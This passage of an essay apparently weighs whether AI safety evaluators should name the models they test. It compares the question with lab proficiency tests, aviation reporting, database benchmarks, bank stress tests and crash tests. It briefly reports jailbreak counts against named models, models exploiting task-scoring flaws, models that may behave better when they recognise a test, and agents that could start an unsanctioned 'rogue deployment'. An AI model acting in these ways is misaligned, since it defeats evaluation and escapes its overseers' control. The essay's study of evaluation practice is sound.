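*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives accountability as one of FAR.AI's reasons for naming models. As described earlier, xAI's Grok 4.5 was more than a hundred times cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least fifty times cheaper.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* adds that FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Experts guided most of the attacks, but random combinations of known techniques produced 63 of the Grok jailbreaks and 18 of the Gemini ones. The two companies therefore can't dismiss the result as the work of unusually skilled attackers.

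Public pressure from the ranking should have a good chance of working, because FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use. A low-ranked developer would therefore have trouble arguing that nobody knows how to do better. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard based on those defences, which governments could require when they buy AI systems.

There is no good evidence yet that xAI or Google strengthened its safeguards because of the ranking, and neither is known to have replied in public. A newer xAI model, Grok 4.7 High, took third place on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. But F5, which sells security products, uses a different test, so its ranking can't show whether Grok improved after July.

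Earlier scores are a reason for doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists named results as they stood in November 2025, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Model | HarmBench (harmful requests) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
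| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The four companies that FAR.AI later tested came in much the same order. Grok was the weakest both times, followed by Gemini, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models well ahead. The tests differ too much to measure change, but eight months after the low scores were published, xAI and Google still had not matched their rivals' safeguards. The way the results were presented may have reduced the pressure to improve. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench but at least 0.92 on the other four tests, so its average was a respectable-looking 0.84.

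Google's record in another FAR.AI test shows that an improvement can disappear in the next model. The test measures how often a model tries to persuade people of harmful things when asked to. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI credits its disclosure of this benchmark and its testing of GPT-5 for fixes by OpenAI and Google that made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer. The post, which also announces new funding, is FAR.AI's own account and doesn't separate the effect of publicity from that of private contact with the companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* later found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made such attempts less than 10 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, reversing the progress made with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naming the models did not prevent this, but without names the public could not have known that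 Google's new model was worse than its old one.

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that its Frontier Hazard Tracker will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's mixed results suggest that it may be hard to tell which developer is ahead. Its Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, following them only 2.3 per cent of the time. But its Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks 62.8 per cent of the time, even more often than Grok 4.7, at 50.9 per cent. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, so most developers can find a good result to advertise. That could still be useful if developers compete on the tests their customers care about.

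### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than individual models. A panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from benchmark scores to whistleblower protection. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year, so companies know they will be graded again.

Eight of the companies were in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Only Meta's grade went up, from D to D+. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower ones. xAI fell from D to F, and from fourth place to seventh.

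These changes are a poor measure of what the index achieved. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade could therefore fall even if its conduct stayed the same. The index also had no comparison group of companies without a public grade.

Legal deadlines may also help explain Meta's rise. The institute credits Meta for a more detailed safety framework, but it also notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and some of them cited what their competitors might do. A public grade seems to be a weak incentive when a company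 thinks that safety would make it fall behind its competitors.

### When developers reveal their own scores

An evaluator might not need to name developers if they will identify themselves. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will often have to reveal it, because buyers will assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

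Suppose the evaluator publishes only the average of 77.2 for the five fictional models, and privately tells each developer its own score. A buyer with no other information expects any of the models to score 77.2. Alder's developer can do better by revealing its 92, and buyers can then work out that the other four average 73.5. Birch's developer now gains by revealing its 85, and so on down the list:

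| Scores revealed so far | Average of the remaining models |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2 |
| Alder | 73.5 |
| Alder and Birch | 69.7 |
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 65.5 |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood | 60 |

Each developer except Elm's has a reason to reveal its model's score once the developers of higher-scoring models have revealed theirs. Dogwood's 71 is the second-lowest score, but it is higher than the 65.5 that buyers would expect if its developer stayed silent. Once Dogwood's developer reveals it, everyone also knows Elm's score, although neither Elm's developer nor the evaluator has published it.

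If every other developer discloses its score, buyers can use the published average to calculate the score of the one that stayed silent. Without the average, they could only guess from the silence how bad the score was. An evaluator that publishes an exact average to protect the weakest model may therefore fail to protect it, even if nobody tries to identify the model by testing.

In practice, unravelling can stop early or not begin. If developers can't prove their claims, Elm's developer can say its model scored 85. The five claimed scores would then average 82.2 instead of 77.2, so buyers would know somebody was lying, but not who. The evaluator could prevent this by agreeing to confirm any score a developer published.

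A contract that forbids developers to reveal their results would also stop the process, and it may do so even if it binds only one developer. Suppose only Alder's developer has signed such a contract. After the developers of Birch and Cedar reveal their scores, the remaining three models average 74.3, because Alder's 92 is still included. Dogwood's developer would now make its model look worse by revealing its 71, so it keeps quiet, as does the developer of Elm, the lowest-scoring model.

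Readers may also fail to conclude that undisclosed results are bad. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one. In theory, players should reveal every number except perhaps 1. In the experiment, they usually revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and they benefited because many guessers guessed too high when told nothing. Guessers did better when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

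Buyers of AI models rarely get that kind of feedback, since they may never learn a model's score if its developer doesn't disclose it. If most buyers remember only the average of 77.2, the developers of Dogwood and Elm benefit from staying silent, and Cedar's developer gains less than a point by disclosing its score. Buyers may also not know whether a silent developer is hiding a bad score or never had its model tested.

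For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute sent companies a survey about practices that outsiders can't easily see, such as whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and hold the top five places. The bottom four, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer. This fits the idea that companies with worse practices keep quiet, but the index partly creates the pattern, because answering the survey is one of its 37 indicators and the experts have less evidence in favour of a company that doesn't answer. A company can therefore lose marks for ignoring the survey, even if readers aren't suspicious of its silence.

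## How do other industries publish safety test results?

Laboratories, airlines, database makers, security companies, banks and car makers all had to choose between names and pseudonyms when publishing results, long before AI developers did. Some chose codes and others chose names, and both approaches have failed, though in different ways.

### Laboratories behind code numbers

Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water or sugar in blood regularly take proficiency tests. An organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the answer. The usual score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, but a laboratory with a z below −3 or above 3 has to find out what went wrong. If the accepted value is 10 micrograms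 of lead per litre and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.6 has a z of 3.2.

The organiser's report lists the laboratories by code, which is the default under ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for these organisers. According to a checklist for the standard's 2023 edition from PJLA, which accredits laboratories and test organisers, only a scheme's operators may know who took part, unless a participant or customer waives confidentiality. Eurachem's *External quality assurance*, a set of training slides for laboratories, adds that legally enforceable agreements cover everything the organiser learns.

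Each laboratory knows its own code, so it can find its row and see how far its result is from the others. This helps it find faults. *ISO/IEC 17043 Conformity assessment*, from another accreditation body, ANAB, describes the results as a possible sign of "an underlying or emerging problem". But a water company that reads that Laboratory 17 had a z-score of 3.2 can't tell whether that is the laboratory it uses. The company relies on the accreditation body, which can ask to see an accredited laboratory's results and can withdraw its accreditation.

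Confidentiality is weaker where tests are compulsory. The US Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require medical laboratories to take proficiency tests for many common analyses, and require the government to give the results to anyone who asks. The law also forbids a laboratory from sending its test samples to another laboratory, which might analyse them more accurately. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way if it recognised an evaluator's prompts and applied stricter safeguards to them than to its customers' prompts.

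### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

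The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report things that went wrong, including their own errors, so it collects incident reports rather than test results. The FAA asked NASA to run it because people would not confide in an agency that could punish them.

The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles aviation safety reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public database. In return for a report, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for breaking its rules if the violation was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident. The reporter must also file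 within ten days and have no other violation in the previous five years.

By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. When the total stood at 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some organisations act anyway. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move the painted X that marks the closed area. This shows that the system is busy and trusted, but doesn't measure how many accidents it has prevented.

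ASRS hides the reporter's identity but names the hazard. Pilots needed to know that the markings were in Los Angeles. The AI equivalent would protect an employee or tester who reported a failure, and would name the model. An anonymised benchmark result identifies the tester and hides the model, so ASRS is not a precedent for publishing AI results under pseudonyms.

NASA also acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. They can show why a mistake happened, but not how often it happens.

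### The survey that NASA would not release

NASA started a telephone survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, to measure how often things went wrong. Between April 2001 and December 2004, its contractor interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 other pilots about bird strikes, near collisions and similar events. The project cost $11.23 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008).

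The survey suggested that such events were more common than other sources indicated. In a presentation of December 2002, the project estimated that 909 flights a year landed without clearance from the tower, while ASRS had recorded 530 in the previous year. The FAA doubted the survey's method, although the gap alone was no reason to distrust it, because ASRS is voluntary and bound to miss some events. In August 2003, NASA and the FAA agreed to hold back the results until working groups from industry and government had reviewed them. The groups met in December 2003 and May 2004 but reached no agreement, and NASA released no results.

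GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, adds that the groups never had access to the raw data. They were supposed to judge whether the data were valid, and publication depended on their judgement.

In 2007 the Associated Press asked for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused, writing that release "could materially affect the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the companies whose pilots had taken part (quoted in National Research Council, 2009). A congressional committee held a hearing within days. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, rejected the letter's wording but said the data probably contained confidential commercial information. He promised to publish what he could without exposing companies or pilots.

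The pilots were at risk because, unlike people who report to ASRS, they had no immunity from the FAA. NASA had promised them confidentiality, but nobody had planned for a public release, so NASA had to hide their identities after collecting the data.

The National Research Council's *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations* describes how NASA redacted its aviation safety interviews before publishing the data. In the first release, on 31 December 2007, NASA gave only the year of each interview, put aircraft into four size classes and flying hours into five bands, and moved rare events into separate tables. It replaced unusually high counts with the next highest value. It also removed the number of flights from most records, so analysts could not calculate how often some events occurred per flight.

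NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2009) notes that the agency compared the risk of exposing pilots under the two versions for the second release, in September 2008. NASA restored the high counts, listed 34 types of aircraft and gave the number of flights in bands. But it split the 26,168 records into more than 100 files and put the pilots in a different random order in each. This amounts to using a new pseudonym for each test, the strictest form of the choice described earlier. As a result, nobody could tell whether the pilot who reported an implausible number of bird strikes had also given implausible answers to all the other questions, which would have been a reason to discard the whole interview.

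Jon Krosnick, the Stanford professor who led the work on the survey's method, said the first release could not be properly analysed. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group behind *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*, that analysts could no longer correct for events that two pilots had both reported. The National Research Council recommended that nobody use the public data to calculate rates of safety events or trends in them.

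Redaction was only part of the reason. The council also found badly worded questions, a sample with too many pilots of wide-body aircraft, and many implausibly large answers. GAO, however, considered the project a successful demonstration that such a survey could work. Both thought NASA had had better options than redaction. The council wrote that NASA should have planned for anonymity when it designed the survey, and GAO noted that other agencies have ways to give suitable researchers access to sensitive data.

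The affair also shows the risk of waiting for validation before publishing. An evaluator can reasonably withhold names while a benchmark is unreliable, as MLCommons does. But if it sets no deadline, and the results would embarrass some of the organisations that must agree, it may never publish the names.

### Databases that researchers could not name

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compared the speed of several databases. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) quotes an account that Oracle performed poorly and its chief, Larry Ellison, was displeased. Oracle then added a term to its licence, now known as the DeWitt clause, that forbade anyone to publish benchmarks of its product. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, also traces the clause to DeWitt's work. Other vendors copied it, and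 by 2003 Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all prohibited benchmarks they had not approved, as Moran (2003) reported in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*.

Databricks, itself a vendor, considers the clause a main reason why published comparisons often give systems anonymous labels such as "DBMS-X". Such a label is enough for a researcher who wants to show that a new technique beats existing ones, but not for a company choosing a database. Besides protecting the vendor of a slow product, the label protects careless researchers, because others can't repeat the test without the product's name and version, and the vendor has little reason to come forward and object that its product was set up badly.

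Vendors that can veto results will tend to approve the flattering ones, so the named results will be too favourable overall. Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena when developers could test several versions of a model and publish the best result.

Vendors do have a case for restricting who can publish benchmarks of their products. Small Datum (2021), a database blog, concedes that benchmarking is hard and that people will get it wrong. It expects plenty of misleading marketing if the clauses restricting publication disappear, but thinks the benefits would outweigh this. It lists four newer products without such a clause, including MongoDB Atlas and CockroachDB.

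Competition has weakened DeWitt clauses, which forbid publishing benchmarks of a product. In 2021 Databricks published an excellent result for itself on a standard test and a less impressive one for its rival Snowflake. It then replaced its own DeWitt clause with a reciprocal one, under which a competitor that publishes a benchmark of Databricks can no longer forbid benchmarks of its own product. But Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons, and that his own company, PlanetScale, used to.

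These tests measure speed, so nobody is hurt if the results stay hidden. A developer's terms of service could restrict safety benchmarks in the same way, even though hiding those results could hurt people.

### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

NSS Labs tested programs that detect attacks on computers, sometimes privately for the vendor and sometimes for a public report. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon program privately, and disputed the results. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS said it would test Falcon publicly too. CrowdStrike objected, so NSS obtained the software through a reseller.

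CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017 to stop it from publishing test results at a large industry conference. A federal judge refused to block publication on 13 February, and NSS published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. CrowdStrike's Falcon was one of two products that received a "Caution" rating, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*.

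The US District Court for the District of Delaware's ruling in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017) depended partly on where NSS had got its information. The contract for the private test barred NSS from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test, and the judge was not convinced that NSS had done so. CrowdStrike's standard terms also forbade customers to let outsiders use Falcon and prohibited competitive analysis. NSS replied that it had never had to click through those terms. The judge found no evidence that NSS knew of the customer's contract, and any breach was already in the past, so there was nothing left for him to forbid. The report also did not reveal trade secrets, because it described how Falcon performed against categories of threat, not how it detected them.

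The judge also thought the public had "a very real interest" in information about products on the market. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 as evidence of that interest. The Act voids terms in standard contracts that stop a customer from assessing a product's performance, but he did not rule that CrowdStrike's terms were void. The decision was also preliminary and made within three days on a thin record, which limits how much it settles.

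The judge reasoned that CrowdStrike could rebut the results in public if they were wrong. Delay would hurt NSS more, because products change so fast that nobody would care about old results.

In May 2019 NSS Labs retracted its incorrect test results for CrowdStrike Falcon and apologised (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, 2019). NSS said that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its preventive features switched on. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders don't know what each side gave up for it. But NSS admitted a specific fault, and CrowdStrike's chief executive had complained in 2017 that NSS ran the tests improperly.

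The correction came 27 months after the report, when, by the judge's own argument, hardly anyone would still have been interested in how Falcon performed in 2017. A right of reply is therefore much more useful before publication, when a vendor can point out that a feature was switched off and the tester can rerun the test. Goel and colleagues skipped this check for their 39 models because they did not intend to name the models.

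If NSS had called Falcon "Product A", the wrong score would have harmed CrowdStrike less, but it would still have been in the table, and CrowdStrike would have had less reason to spend two years fighting it.

Vendors can also gain too much influence over tests. In September 2018 NSS brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other security companies and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization. It accused them of allowing product tests only by organisations that followed a protocol the vendors supported. CrowdStrike called the suit groundless and described NSS as a "pay-to-play" business. The settlement ended CrowdStrike's part in the case without resolving who was right about the protocol.

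### Stress tests for banks

In a stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Supervisors usually keep their assessments of individual banks secret, in case depositors rush to withdraw their money. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US supervisors instead published results for each of the 19 largest banking groups by name. Ten needed more capital, totalling about $75 billion. The banks could not opt out, and the US Treasury had promised to provide the capital if investors would not.

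No bank run followed, and the banks raised most of the money privately. The government was supporting banks in many other ways at the time, so publication doesn't fully explain this outcome. Investors may have learned little from the names. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, concluded from share prices that they had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much.

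In July 2010, European supervisors stress-tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Both Irish banks in the test passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Although the published results named each bank, the test had been too lenient for a pass to mean much.

Goldstein and Leitner's *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018) works out when a supervisor should reveal what it knows. Suppose that five banks each hold one asset, that these are worth 92, 85, 78, 71 and 60, and that only the supervisor knows which is which. Each bank has to sell its asset and will fail if it gets less than 75. If the supervisor says nothing, buyers pay the average of 77.2 for each asset, and all five banks survive. If the supervisor publishes every value, the two weakest banks get 71 and 60 and fail. Disclosure here destroys a kind of insurance that the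 banks were providing to one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

In worse times the same silence is disastrous. Suppose that each bank now needs 80:

| What the supervisor publishes | Survivors if each bank needs 75 | Survivors if each bank needs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| The name of the weakest bank | 4 | 4 |
| Every bank's value | 3 | 2 |

If the supervisor publishes nothing, every bank gets 77.2 for its asset and fails. If the supervisor names only the weakest bank, buyers pay 81.5 for each of the other four banks' assets, which is enough for those banks to survive. The best policy is therefore to publish nothing when the average bank is sound, and to disclose some of the results when it isn't. This example assumes that strong banks will sell at an average price, but a bank that knows its asset is worth 92 might refuse. In their fuller model, Goldstein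 and Leitner find that the best rule can then be much more complicated.

This argument gives little support to hiding AI results, because it depends on weak banks being worth saving. A bank's failure harms people far beyond its customers, but if buyers leave Elm for Alder, Elm's developer loses money and the public is probably safer. A bank can also fail just because people believe it is weak, whereas a bad score doesn't weaken Elm's safeguards.

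### Car crash tests

Car-safety organisations routinely publish ratings for named models. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, began crashing new cars into a barrier and publishing the results by model in the late 1970s. It buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't refuse a test or send a specially strengthened car. Since 2007, US rules have required new cars' price stickers to show NHTSA's star ratings, so buyers see them without having to look for a report.

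Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, published its first results in 1997. The Rover 100 received one star for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it within a year, though its basic design dated from 1980. Volvo's S40 earned four stars in July 1997, after manufacturers had complained that the test was too severe for any car to do so.

A car safety rating is only useful if it predicts injuries in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the ratings with records of two-car collisions. For serious and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but the ratings did not predict minor injuries. Chatbot evaluators have no comparable accident records to check their scores against.

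Carmakers have also designed cars to do well on specific tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating. The institute then introduced a separate rating for the passenger's side, which it could do because it runs its own programme and doesn't need manufacturers' approval. AI evaluators can add new attacks for the same reason, though this makes scores from different years harder to compare.

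### What separates codes from names

| Practice | What the public sees | Can those tested refuse? | Main purpose | Who could exploit a known weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency tests | Codes | Often, but they may lose accreditation | Learning | Nobody, in most cases |
| ASRS | The hazard, without the reporter | Yes | Learning | Regulators or employers, against the reporter |
| Databases under DeWitt clauses | Pseudonyms, or results the vendor approves | Yes, through the licence | Research and choice | Nobody, in most cases |
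| Security products | Names | Sometimes, by contract | Choice | Attackers |
| Banks | Names, since 2009 | No | Confidence and repair | Depositors and investors who rush to leave |
| Cars | Names | No | Choice | Nobody, in most cases |

**Voluntary participation** is the clearest reason to publish results under codes instead of names. If ASRS exposed pilots, they would stop reporting and it would have nothing to publish. Car makers and large banks can't prevent their tests by refusing to take part. Tests of public AI models resemble crash tests because they rarely depend on the developer's consent, while tests before release are closer to proficiency tests. The comparison with cars is imperfect even for public models, because a developer can change a hosted model the day after the test, while a car bought from a dealer stays the same. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test,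 as some cars have. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Publishing results under codes suits tests meant to help participants learn, but buyers need names to make a choice. AI benchmarks serve both purposes, and the hospital studies suggest that public reporting may also make those tested more likely to act on what they learn. Codes would hide frontier AI developers less well than laboratories, because there are only a few such developers, while a laboratory scheme may have dozens or hundreds of participants. Laboratories also have accreditation bodies that act for customers who can't see the names, and AI mostly lacks an equivalent. A government institute that receives named AI results can fill part of that role, but only if it has the power to act on bad results.

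**The risk of helping attackers** is a weaker reason to replace names with codes than it first appears. Testers of security products publish names even though attackers would like to know which product is weak, and NSS still kept Falcon's inner workings out of its report. An AI evaluator that tests safeguards can likewise publish names and withhold methods. The comparison doesn't hold for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high-scoring model, unlike a high-scoring security product, may be more useful to a criminal. The American stress test suggests another condition for publishing names, since help was ready before the bad news came out. The nearest AI equivalent is to let a developer repair a failure before the evaluator publishes it.

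Evaluators can justify publishing results under codes instead of product names for a time if their test is immature. NSS published a named result for a badly configured product and had to withdraw it. Designers of ISO's laboratory tests know what a correct answer looks like, and designers of crash tests know what a survivable crash looks like, but AI evaluators often have to rely on a grader that makes mistakes. However, car makers sell a design for years, so a rating that takes months to check is still useful when it appears, whereas an AI model may be obsolete by then. If evaluators wait to name models until a benchmark is as well established as a crash test, the models may no longer be in use.

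## Who decides what is published about a model?

An evaluator may need permission from Elm's developer to publish a score that names Elm, and the developer can set conditions before allowing a test. The developer also publishes its own account of Elm, choosing which tests to report and how to describe them. Lawmakers have begun to require such accounts but leave developers a lot of freedom over what to include.

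### Testing with and without the developer's help

Anyone can test a public model through an ordinary paid account, but they have to accept the developer's terms of service. The terms may forbid benchmarking, which is one of the two reasons MLCommons gives for why some systems are missing from its named results. Testing safeguards carries an extra risk for the evaluator because it involves asking for harmful help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such requests violate developers' usage policies, and that companies' promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Even so, Cisco, Gray Swan and FAR.AI have published named results for closed models.

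An evaluator that needs access before release, or a version without safeguards, usually signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that obliges it to keep certain information confidential. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies allowed in late 2025, partly from the companies' own answers to a survey:

| Developer and model | What outside evaluators could publish |
|---|---|
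| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Independent tests of the released model, without approval; tests before release, only with approval |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Their findings, after Anthropic's review and possible redaction |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Their findings, after xAI's review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Their findings, without approval, once the model was out |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No stated right to publish; Google wrote the reports itself |
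| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

OpenAI also has the final say over its system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model at release. OpenAI shows evaluators its summary of their findings so that they can correct factual errors, but they can't insist that a bad result appears. For GPT-5, one evaluator, the non-profit METR, published its full report, so readers could look beyond OpenAI's summary.

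Google named the model but not the outside organisations that tested it. Its own experts rated how serious those organisations' findings were. Readers who doubt Google's account of the tests don't know which organisations to ask.

Contracts can also protect the evaluator. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Z.ai told the institute or stated publicly that they don't keep the prompts and answers from outside tests, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically possible. Without such a promise, an evaluator that sends its held-out test set to a developer's servers has to trust the developer not to train on it.

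### Two versions of one review

METR has published unusually full accounts of the terms it works under. In May 2026 it released its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An appendix describes the review process.

Anthropic shared non-public material on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, so the company knew the criticisms well before publication. Under their NDA, Anthropic also reviewed the finished text, mainly so that it could remove sensitive information. METR could have told readers about any removals, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general veto, so it could have stopped METR from publishing the review.

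Anthropic would have had trouble using the veto quietly, because it had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. The veto doesn't seem to have made METR timid either. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated any such field. That conclusion was still fairly comfortable for Anthropic, and the episode can't show what would have happened if METR had found the risk to be high. METR wants to move to contracts that let developers redact reviews but not veto them.

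Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could therefore have answered "Unlikely" even if each of them had put the chance at 40 per cent.

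Five employees first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then stated in its report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers of the system card could learn that five people had changed or clarified their answers, but only someone with access to private information could have found the miscount.

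METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, so it wrote two versions of its review. In the original, METR treats the miscount as a significant issue. In the updated version, it assumes that Anthropic will make the correction, and so finds no fault with how the company presented its evidence. METR published both and recommends the original. Someone who read only the updated version would not learn about the mistake until the appendix.

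METR (2026) had also published two versions of an earlier review of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The first covered the 11 February version of Anthropic's report, and the second covered the 3 March revision. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) and Anthropic each revised their documents several times as they exchanged drafts and evidence. Such exchanges probably make both documents more accurate. But a developer doesn't need a veto to point out an error, and publishing both versions of a review lets readers see what the developer's comments changed.

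A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section on automated research, but the section relied heavily on internal tests and a survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A rule requiring developers to mark redactions would not have revealed these omissions.

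Outside review of these reports also remains largely voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company in the public interest, could have requested an external review of its August 2026 risk report but had not.

### A report the companies could not veto

METR obtained better terms for a larger project in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the AI agents they used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

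METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could reveal. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies had the right to block. It sent them a draft for information a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

The companies still had a lot of influence over what was published, because each could redact non-public information about itself or have METR report it anonymously. METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. Readers know which companies took part, but can't always tell which one a finding concerns or whether something is missing.

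Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If Elm's developer did so, readers would not know that Elm had ever been in the study, so they would have no reason to ask why it was missing or to suspect a bad score. Publishing the list of invited companies before the tests begin would be a simple remedy.

METR also held back some material by choice. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with them, and that this affected the project's design and some of its judgements. Leaving out claims that are hard to defend is good practice. Avoiding comparisons is worse for readers, since a buyer or regulator may need them. It also shows that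 a developer can influence a report without a contractual right to change it, if the evaluator hopes to work with that developer again.

### Two rivals that tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and on 27 August both published the results, naming the models. Each company ran tests it had developed for its own models. Each relaxed some of the external filters on its service so that the other could study how the models themselves behaved.

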